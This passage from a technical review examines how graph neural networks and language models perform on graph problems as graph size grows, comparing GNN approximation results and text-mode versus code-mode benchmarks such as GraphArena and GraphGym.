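LEHD's average gap of 77% does not mean that its tours were 77% too long, because Feng and colleagues define the gap differently from most work on routes. Their gap cannot exceed 100%, and a solver that produces no valid answer within the hour gets 100%. If LEHD had failed on 14 of the 19 hard problems and had a 10% gap on the other five, its average would have been about 76%. The figure does show that LEHD was of little use on these problems.

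Feng and colleagues attribute much of the drop to training. Earlier studies usually trained and tested on artificial graphs of one size, whereas FrontierCO's test problems differ from the training graphs in both size and structure. The results therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of unfamiliar structure. Learned solvers also ran out of memory on four of the eight problems.

### Training on small graphs and testing on larger ones

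The best evidence of size generalisation on an NP-hard problem comes from a network modelled on a classical algorithm. He and Vitercik (2025), in *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained the network on graphs of 16 nodes and tested it on graphs of up to 1,024. One of their tasks was to find the vertex cover with the lowest total node weight.

The classical algorithm builds the cover by reducing node weights in rounds. In each round, it divides each node's remaining weight by the number of uncovered edges at that node. For each uncovered edge, it then takes the smaller of the results at the edge's two ends and subtracts it from the remaining weight of both. A node joins the cover when its remaining weight reaches zero.

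In the five-node example with every weight equal to 1, C has three edges, so each can contribute 1/3 to C's weight. A, B and D have two edges each, which allows 1/2 per edge, and E has one, which allows 1. In the first round, the edges A–B and D–E contribute 1/2 to each endpoint, and the three edges at C contribute 1/3. The contributions to C now equal its weight, so C joins the cover. A–B and D–E remain uncovered, and A, B and D each have 1/6 of their weight left. In the second round, these two edges contribute 1/6 to each endpoint, and A, B and D join the cover.

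The result has weight 4, and the best cover, B, C and D, has weight 3. The algorithm never returns a cover more than twice as heavy as the best one. No node receives more than its weight in payments, and every cover includes at least one end of every edge, so any cover weighs at least as much as the total payments, which is 2⅓ here. The algorithm's cover consists of nodes whose payments add up to their full weight, and each payment goes to two nodes, so this cover weighs at most twice the total payments.

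He and Vitercik's network has a node for every node of the graph and another for every edge. In each round, each edge takes the minimum over messages from its two ends, and each node then sums the messages from its edges. These are the operations the algorithm needs, and the researchers proved that suitable weights make the network reproduce it exactly.

They trained it on the algorithm's intermediate steps and also on the best covers, which an exact solver can find quickly for 16 nodes. This table gives the weight of each network's cover divided by the weight of the algorithm's cover, so a number below 1 means that the network did better than the algorithm:

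| Network | 16 nodes | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.943 | 0.966 | 0.958 | 0.957 |
| Trained without the best covers | 0.995 | 1.001 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Trained without the algorithm's steps | 1.142 | 1.110 | 1.091 | 1.095 |
| Mean in place of the matching operations | 1.031 | 1.079 | 1.107 | 1.126 |
| GIN | 0.987 | 1.097 | 1.109 | 1.116 |
| GAT | 0.962 | 1.072 | 1.108 | 1.125 |

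The full network's advantage over the algorithm hardly changes between 16 and 1,024 nodes. GIN and GAT, trained only on the best covers, are slightly ahead of the algorithm at 16 nodes and about 12% behind it at 1,024. The network with the matching operations but without the best covers only reproduces the algorithm. The full network seems to have learned a small improvement that still works on graphs 64 times larger.

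The improvement is only about 4%, measured against the algorithm that the network imitates rather than the best cover. The improvement also depends on the kind of graph. On random graphs unlike those in training, the ratio rose from 0.934 at 64 nodes to 0.993 at 1,024, so most of the advantage disappeared. On a related problem, minimum hitting set, the network did slightly worse than the algorithm at 1,024 nodes.

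Exact methods are also practical at some of these sizes. Gurobi, a commercial solver, took an average of 79 seconds on the 500-node graphs it solved, and 73 seconds when it started from the network's cover.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks*. Max-Cut is the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. In the five-node example, the best cut has four edges, because at most two of the triangle's edges can run between the groups.

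Solvers often begin with an easier problem called a semidefinite relaxation. It gives each node an arrow of length 1 that may point in any direction, instead of putting the node in one of two groups. An edge counts for more the further apart its two arrows point. On the triangle, the best arrangement has the arrows 120 degrees apart, so each edge counts for 0.75 and the total is 2.25, above the true maximum of 2. The relaxation's maximum is never smaller than the best cut.

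Chen and colleagues trained a GNN to predict this relaxed value. They trained it on random graphs of 100 nodes and tested it on larger ones:

| Nodes | Average gap to the exact relaxed value |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 150 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 4.1% |

The gap is almost seven times larger at twice the training size. It measures the distance to the relaxed value, so it doesn't show how good a cut the network would find. Chen and colleagues also kept the chance of an edge between any two nodes at 10%, so the average number of neighbours rose from about 10 to about 20. Yehudai and colleagues found that such a change alone can cause errors on larger graphs.

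An exact Max-Cut solver splits the problem into smaller cases and discards a case when the upper limit on its cut value is no higher than the best cut found so far. The network supplies that limit, and a correction step guarantees that it is never too low. A bad prediction therefore makes the solver check more cases, but the solver still finds the best cut.

On one set of 100-node graphs, the solver took 75 minutes on average with the network and more than 11 hours with a conventional method, although it checked 17% more cases with the network. Chen and colleagues say that the solver with the network still does not consistently beat the best classical solvers, such as BiqCrunch, which use additional techniques to tighten the limits.

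Graph colouring is the task of colouring a graph's nodes with as few colours as possible so that no two neighbours share a colour. Le, Zhao and Weber (2026), in *Contrastive Neural Algorithmic Reasoning for Graph Coloring*, trained GNNs on rings of 50 to 200 nodes and ran them on rings of about 7,000. Their best network coloured each large ring in less than a tenth of a second, but it used about 1.4 times as many colours as a greedy algorithm.

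It also left about 1.3% of the edges with the same colour at both ends, which is within the 5% that Le and colleagues allowed. A greedy colouring has no conflicts, so the network did worse on both measures, and its colourings would not be feasible answers by GraphArena's standard. On one family of larger graphs, the networks needed only three-quarters as many colours as the greedy algorithm, but almost 5% of the edges were in conflict, so those colourings would not be feasible either.

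### Limits on approximation and the results of October 2026

The guarantee for vertex cover, a cover at most twice as heavy as the lightest one, has not improved for decades. In 2008, Subhash Khot and Oded Regev showed that if P differs from NP and the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed factor below 2.

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns systems of constraints in which the value of one variable determines the value of another. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which almost all the constraints can hold at once from systems in which almost none can. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The limit on approximating vertex cover now depends only on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

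In *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?* (2023), Yau and colleagues proved that message-passing networks of polynomial size can represent the best possible polynomial-time approximation algorithms for a broad class of constraint problems, if the Unique Games Conjecture holds. Max-Cut belongs to this class, with each edge as a constraint that its two ends must be in different groups. The best known polynomial-time guarantee for Max-Cut is about 87.8% of the largest cut, and it comes from the semidefinite relaxation, which represents each node as a vector. A GNN can in principle match this guarantee, and if the conjecture holds, no polynomial-time method can improve on it unless P equals NP.

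This result concerns which networks exist and does not show that training will find the right weights. The Max-Cut network that Chen and colleagues trained became less accurate as graphs grew. The limits also apply to guarantees on the worst possible graphs, so they don't conflict with He and Vitercik's network beating its algorithm by 4% on average. On many ordinary graphs, classical solvers come far closer to the best answer than the guarantees require.

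The proof changes little for the other GraphArena tasks. Earlier work had already shown, without using the conjecture, that approximating the largest clique or independent set is much harder than approximating a vertex cover. An exact solution to vertex cover gives an exact solution to independent set, but an approximation guarantee for vertex cover gives almost no guarantee for independent set. Suppose that the smallest cover of a 100-node graph has 50 nodes. A cover of 90 nodes is less than twice as large, but it leaves an independent set of only 10 nodes, where the largest has 50.

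When a detour is never shorter than the direct route, as in GraphArena's round-trip problems, Christofides' algorithm guarantees a round trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

In the second result of October 2026, which concerns exact answers, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with $n$ variables grows at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$. Algorithms can now solve 3-SAT in time whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$, though that time is still not polynomial.

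The refutation also applies to three of GraphArena's tasks. We can write the question of whether a graph of $N$ nodes has an independent set of at least $k$ nodes as a 3-SAT problem. It uses one true/false variable per node and one clause per edge, which forbids choosing both ends of the edge. Counting the chosen nodes adds a number of variables proportional to $N$, so the total is also proportional to $N$. The new algorithms therefore solve the problem in time whose exponent grows more slowly than $N$. The same translation works for vertex cover and clique.

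At 30 nodes, this makes no practical difference, and checking a billion subsets is still simpler. For example, an exponent of $100N/\log_2 N$ grows more slowly than $N$, but it is larger than $N$ on every graph with fewer than $2^{100}$ nodes.

The refutation removes the main reason to believe that every exact algorithm for the travelling salesman problem needs time exponential in the number of cities. But it does not directly provide a faster algorithm. Describing the order of $N$ cities takes more than a fixed number of true/false variables per city, so the same translation does not improve on Held-Karp.

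## The view that the language model should write the program

A language model's mistakes add up when it works through an algorithm in words, but if it writes a program instead, a computer carries out the steps. Supporters argue that the model then only has to recognise the problem and write a suitable algorithm, or call one from a library. A correct program gives the right answer on graphs of every size, so it generalises to larger graphs in the strongest sense.

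### The same program on 10 nodes and 10,000

This Python function carries out breadth-first search. It needs a table of each node's neighbours and a source node, and it returns the distance from the source to every node it can reach:

```python
from collections import deque

def distances(neighbours, source):
    dist = {source: 0}
    queue = deque([source])
    while queue:
        u = queue.popleft()
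        for v in neighbours[u]:
            if v not in dist:
                dist[v] = dist[u] + 1
                queue.append(v)
    return dist
```

At each step, the program takes the node that has waited longest in the queue and looks at its neighbours. Any neighbour without a distance is given the node's distance plus 1 and joins the queue. Nodes leave the queue in order of distance, so the first route to reach a node is always a shortest route. This holds for a graph of any size.

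The next table compares two connected graphs that have as many edges as nodes. For text mode, it assumes that the model uses 25 tokens each time it checks an edge and makes one error that makes the answer wrong in every 200 edges, about the rate implied by Qwen3-32B's scores.

| | 10 nodes | 10,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the function | 10 | 10 |
| Steps the computer takes | about 30 | about 30,000 |
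| Prompt that includes the graph | 225 tokens | 117,113 tokens |
| Tokens to search in words | about 500 | about 500,000 |
| Chance of no slip in words | 95% | practically zero |

The computer needs about a hundredth of a second for the larger graph. If the graph is in a file, the prompt only needs the file's name and format, so the model does the same amount of work in both cases.

A program that passes every test on small graphs can fail on large ones. For example, a Python search function that calls itself once for each new node works on a chain of 10 nodes but stops with an error on a chain of 10,000, because Python by default allows only about 1,000 nested calls. The model therefore has to write a program that is both correct and practical at the larger size.

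### Code mode from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini

In the first GraphArena tests, in 2024, Tang and colleagues found that having GPT-4o write code raised its accuracy on large polynomial-time problems from 43.5% to 51.1% but lowered it on small ones from 76.9% to 62.7%. Accuracy with code was also almost 12 points lower on large graphs than on small ones, although a correct program should not get worse at 50 nodes. Some of the programs were probably wrong, and copying the graph from the prompt into the program probably failed more often when the graph was larger. DeepSeek-V3 later reached 82.9% on the same large problems without writing code, so a stronger model reasoning in text can beat a weaker one that writes programs.

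Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *GCoder*, trained small language models to write graph programs. They built 49,224 training examples, mostly from the documentation of NetworkX, a Python library of graph algorithms. In a second stage, they had the model write many programs for the same problem, ran them, and trained it to prefer the ones that gave the right answer. The version based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 94.4% on 13 tasks. When they also wrote code, the original Llama model scored 42.6% and GPT-4o scored 81.1%. On two of the tasks, one of them shortest path, GCoder stayed near 100% at every graph size tested.

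GCoder also received a file containing a web graph of 1.9 million nodes and 4.5 million edges, and wrote a program to find the smallest set of edges that touches every node. The program's answer matched a conventional solver's. One success on one problem is little evidence of reliability, but writing that edge list into a prompt would take at least 27 million tokens, so the model could not have attempted the problem in text mode.

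Hu and colleagues argue that researchers have underestimated ordinary models by asking them to carry out algorithms instead of designing them. In their method, Simple-RTC (reasoning then coding), the model first restates the problem without its data and fixes a format for the input and output. It then writes a short program that extracts the nodes and edges from the prompt by matching text patterns. Next, it designs an algorithm in pseudocode, which it then translates into Python.

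They compared this method with text mode and with GraphTeam, an earlier system in which several copies of a language model look up library documentation and write code. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model. These are the percentages of correct answers on GraphArena's large graphs:

| Task | Text mode | GraphTeam | Simple-RTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 77.6 | 6.0 | 100.0 |
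| Shortest distance | 42.6 | 56.0 | 99.4 |
| Connected components | 24.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Diameter | 1.6 | 6.0 | 100.0 |
| Maximum clique | 6.4 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| Maximum independent set | 1.4 | 26.0 | 98.6 |
| Minimum vertex cover | 7.4 | 2.0 | 96.6 |
| Maximum common subgraph | 1.2 | 0.0 | 68.6 |
| Travelling salesman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.2 |

The results leave out edit distance, as do the same group's text-mode results. Still, a weak model with the right procedure beat every text-mode model and GNN tested on GraphArena, including on the NP-complete tasks. For the travelling salesman problem, it designed a Held-Karp-type method, which is fast enough for 20 airports. The two code systems also differed widely. GraphTeam scored 98% on small common-neighbour problems but 6% on large ones, so code mode alone does not guarantee good results on larger graphs.

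The scores for Simple-RTC may be weaker evidence of the model's consistency than they seem. One program can solve every problem of the same type, so 500 correct answers may depend on a single good program. Reusing a program also has a practical advantage, since the work of writing it does not grow with the number of problems.

Stronger models have been tested on larger graphs. In GrAlgoBench, Zhang and colleagues had three models from 2025 solve the same problems with and without running code. This table gives the share of problems for which each model's most common answer was right, on graphs of 121 to 160 nodes, with text mode first and code mode second:

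| Task | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest triangle | 42.2 → 88.0 | 83.3 → 88.0 | 70.0 → 99.0 |
| Nodes within k steps | 10.0 → 96.7 | 33.3 → 100 | 13.3 → 100 |
| Minimum spanning tree | 0 → 84.0 | 0 → 90.0 | 0 → 100 |

All three models failed every text-mode attempt at the spanning-tree problems, but with code they were right at least once on 88%, 92% and 100% of the graphs. Code mode also made the answers more consistent. Qwen3-32B counted the nodes within k steps correctly at least once on 36% of the graphs in text mode, but its most common answer was right on only 10%. With code, both figures were 96.7%.

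### GraphGym's three modes by graph size

GraphGym has the widest range of sizes, and it separates two kinds of code mode. In file mode, the prompt gives the location of a file and the program reads the graph from it. In inline mode, the prompt contains the whole graph and the model has to get it into the program. Wang and colleagues tested 15 models in both kinds of code mode and 16 in text mode. These are the average percentages of correct answers, with each of six model families counting equally:

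| Nodes | File mode | Inline mode | Text mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.7 | 77.9 | 66.7 |
| 100 | 74.3 | 52.3 | 38.8 |
| 1,000 | 71.4 | 23.1 | 19.8 |
| 10,000 | 46.3 | 14.2 | 10.4 |

On 10-node graphs, the two code modes are about equally accurate and only 11 points ahead of text mode. At 1,000 nodes, file mode is about three times as accurate as either other mode. Inline mode is barely more accurate than text mode at that size, so most of the advantage of code on large graphs depends on keeping the graph out of the prompt.

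### The drop in file mode at 10,000 nodes

File mode also seems to lose a third of its accuracy between 1,000 and 10,000 nodes. Wang and colleagues attribute this loss mainly to programs that exceeded a 60-second limit. For DeepSeek-V3.2, they report timeouts in 42.8% of the 10,000-node cases and wrong answers in 6.7%.

Their other tables suggest a different cause. The scores count 404 cases at every size, which is two descriptions of each of 202 tasks. But the programs that generate the graphs had a time limit of their own, ten minutes, and did not produce a graph for every task at the larger sizes. The number of missing cases matches the number of errors for o4-mini exactly:

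| Nodes | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a graph | 202 | 193 | 186 | 118 |
| Missing cases (404 − 2 × tasks) | 0 | 18 | 32 | 168 |
| o4-mini's errors in file mode | 0 | 18 | 32 | 168 |
| o4-mini's accuracy, all 404 cases | 85.9 | 81.9 | 79.0 | 49.5 |
| o4-mini's accuracy, errors left out | 85.9 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 84.7 |

o4-mini's errors were probably cases for which no graph existed, and its accuracy probably hardly changed between 10 and 10,000 nodes. This is an inference from the published counts that Wang and colleagues do not make.

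Other figures suggest that the label "timeout" may cover many cases that never ran. Errors make up 39% to 42% of the 10,000-node cases for all 15 models, although the models' accuracy ranges from 24% to 52%. If slow programs caused the errors, their number should vary with each model's skill at programming. In text mode, where there is no program to time out, Llama-4-Scout has 18 errors at 100 nodes and 169 at 10,000.

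Dividing the average file-mode scores by the share of cases that exist gives 77.7%, 77.8%, 77.5% and 79.3% for the four sizes. With the same correction, text-mode scores still fall from 66.7% to 17.8%.

The corrected scores probably overstate file mode's accuracy at 10,000 nodes. Tasks whose graphs take a long time to generate are more likely to be among the 84 missing, and Wang and colleagues call the remaining tasks "a slightly easier subset". At 10,000 nodes, o4-mini's accuracy would be 49.5% if it failed every missing task and about 85% if it did as well on them as on the others.

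A separate test in the same paper suggests a modest decline. Wang and colleagues tested six models on 12 tasks with graphs of increasing size, up to the largest that would fit in each model's context window. These largest graphs averaged about 1,100 to 7,200 nodes, depending on the model. Average file-mode accuracy fell from 73.2% on 10-node graphs to 64.6% on the largest, while text-mode accuracy fell from 47.2% to 8.3%. In file mode, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super went from 78.3% to 79.2%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 87.5% to 54.2%. Each score covers at most 24 cases, so one case changes it by about four points, but one or two cases can't explain DeepSeek-V3.2's drop. Its programs may have been correct but too slow.

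### Copying the graph out of the prompt

Inline mode fails for a simpler reason. Many models copy the graph from the prompt into the program, and with a large graph they reach the response limit before they get to the algorithm. With labels of up to three digits, each edge takes about six tokens. GraphGym's 1,000-node graphs have 7,360 edges on average, so copying one takes about 44,000 tokens, while the usual response limit was 8,192.

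Copying the graph also introduces mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that, on average, 54.5% of inline programs reproduced the graph exactly. The rate was 14.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 88.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Average accuracy was 39.0% when they judged only the code that solves the problem, and 24.5% when the program also had to contain the right graph.

Models that did not try to copy the graph scored higher. On graphs that filled the context window, DeepSeek-R1 often wrote only the solving function and still scored 50% in inline mode, while Gemma-4-31B and Qwen2.5-7B scored zero.

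This objection applies only when the model copies the graph into its program. The program can instead read the graph from a file. If the graph has to be in the prompt, Simple-RTC has the model write a pattern that picks out the edges, and a program applies the pattern to the prompt's text. A pattern that finds ten edges written as `[0, 1]` will also find 10,000 in the same format, so the response stays short.

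Both replies depend on the graph having a regular format. If the only record of who knows whom is a long novel, no simple pattern will extract the friendships, and the model has to read the text itself. The program will then compute an exact answer for a graph that includes every mistake the model made while reading.

### Library calls and less familiar problems

For many standard tasks, the model does not need to write the ten lines above. NetworkX finds a shortest distance with one call, `nx.shortest_path_length(G, s, t)`. High scores in code mode may therefore show that a model remembers a function's name, and two findings suggest that this matters.

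In GraphGym, libraries cover most of the classical tasks but usually not the LeetCode tasks. Wang and colleagues found that two strong models in code mode scored 74.1% and 80.6% on the classical tasks, but 59.4% and 58.1% on the LeetCode tasks. Average file-mode accuracy also fell from 74.1% on single problems to 52.9% on combinations of four.

Hu and colleagues collected 239 graph problems from programming competitions, most of which have no ready-made library function. Simple-RTC scored 33.7%, compared with 14.3% for GPT-4o-mini in text mode and less than 10% for the earlier code systems. The score rose considerably when a stronger model, such as DeepSeek-R1, designed the algorithm and GPT-4o-mini still wrote the code.

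GCoder shows how narrow a model trained on library functions can be. On four tasks outside its training set, including maximum clique, it scored at most 20%. When the researchers added one or two relevant example programs to the prompt, it reached 100% on clique and vertex cover. Other groups found that it transfers badly. Hu and colleagues measured 5.6% for it on GraphArena, and in GraphGym, Wang and colleagues' reproduction did worse than the model it started from. The GCoder paper reports almost 70% on GraphArena's diameter task without example programs, while Hu and colleagues found less than 5%. The cause of that disagreement is unclear, but a model whose score depends so heavily on the setup is not dependable on new problems.

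In GraphGym, adding library documentation to the prompt lowered average accuracy in code mode, although adding descriptions of common algorithms and worked examples improved text mode. The documentation helped mainly when the problem was a classical one stated in graph terms. When the problem was presented as a story, such as one about deliveries, the documentation could steer the model to the wrong algorithm, which makes the program wrong even if the model codes that algorithm correctly.

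Small differences in wording can have the same effect. No further node can join a maximal clique, while a maximum clique is the largest in the graph. In the five-node example, {D, E} is a maximal clique because no other node is a neighbour of both, but {A, B, C} is larger. A model that returns the first maximal clique it finds will sometimes be right on small graphs, but less often on large ones with many cliques of different sizes.

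These results limit the case for code mode but do not undermine the claim that it generalises to larger graphs. Scores fall when the problem is less familiar or has more parts, and those difficulties are the same at 10 nodes as at 10,000. In code mode, whether a model can handle a larger graph depends on whether it can solve the problem at all.

### Correct programs that never finish

For NP-complete tasks, a program can be correct for graphs of every size but too slow to run on large ones. To find a maximum clique with NetworkX, a program can list every maximal clique and keep the largest. A graph of $N$ nodes can have up to $3^{N/3}$ maximal cliques. That is 59,049 for 30 nodes, which a computer can list quickly, but about $5 \times 10^{47}$ for 300 nodes. Most graphs have far fewer, so the program often finishes on graphs much larger than 30 nodes, but this is not guaranteed.

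The Held-Karp algorithm for the travelling salesman problem takes about $N^2 \times 2^N$ steps whatever the distances are. At 100 million steps per second, the times are:

| Cities | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 × 10⁸ | 4 seconds |
| 30 | 1 × 10¹² | about 3 hours |
| 40 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | about 7 months |

It would also run out of memory long before reaching 40 cities. Simple-RTC's near-perfect scores on GraphArena's NP-complete tasks therefore depend on the graphs having at most 30 nodes. Its weakest result, 68.6%, is on finding the largest common structure of two molecules, where the number of possible matchings grows even faster.

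A polynomial-time program can also be slow. On a graph with 10,000 nodes and 14,899 edges, the average for GraphGym's largest size, finding the diameter with a breadth-first search from every node takes about 400 million steps. In Python, this could take half a minute or more, which is close to GraphGym's 60-second limit. A better program would use a faster language or skip most of the searches.

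The model does not have to write an exact algorithm itself. It can call a specialised solver such as KaMIS, which handles independent set problems with a million nodes, or write a greedy program whose answer may not be the best. Either choice requires the model to identify that the problem is hard and that the graph is too large for the obvious method. GraphArena and GraphGym hardly test whether it can do this, because GraphArena's graphs are small and many of GraphGym's slowest tasks are probably among the missing cases.

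### Whether code counts as reasoning

The disagreement over code mode is partly about what the tests are for. Zhang and colleagues found the large gains from code mode in GrAlgoBench but still chose text mode as their main test. They argue that running code does the hardest parts of the problem for the model, remembering the graph and carrying out each step, so the test no longer measures the model's own reasoning. Xu and colleagues also chose text mode as the main test for GT Bench, and describe code as testing "an additional capability", turning a problem into an executable algorithm.

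Hu and colleagues argue that reasoning consists of analysing the problem and designing an algorithm, and that repeating the algorithm's steps is better left to a computer. For the same reason, they criticise two code-based systems, GraphTeam and GCoder, for learning which library function to call instead of how to solve the problem.

Both sides have a point, because answering in words and writing code measure different things. The models that never found a minimum spanning tree in words usually found one with code. This is good evidence that they knew an algorithm, or at least which function to call, but weak evidence that they could have invented one.

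Text mode may still measure something useful beyond graphs. Zhang and colleagues found that models' scores on GrAlgoBench had a correlation of 0.77 with their scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.60 with LongBench-v2, a test of understanding long documents. Some correlation would appear in any case, because stronger models tend to do better on most tests. But many tasks, such as following a long legal argument, also require a model to keep track of many dependent steps and can't be solved by running a simple program. Solving a graph problem in text mode resembles those tasks more closely than calling a library does. The text-mode score hardly matters to someone who needs the shortest route through 10,000 road junctions.
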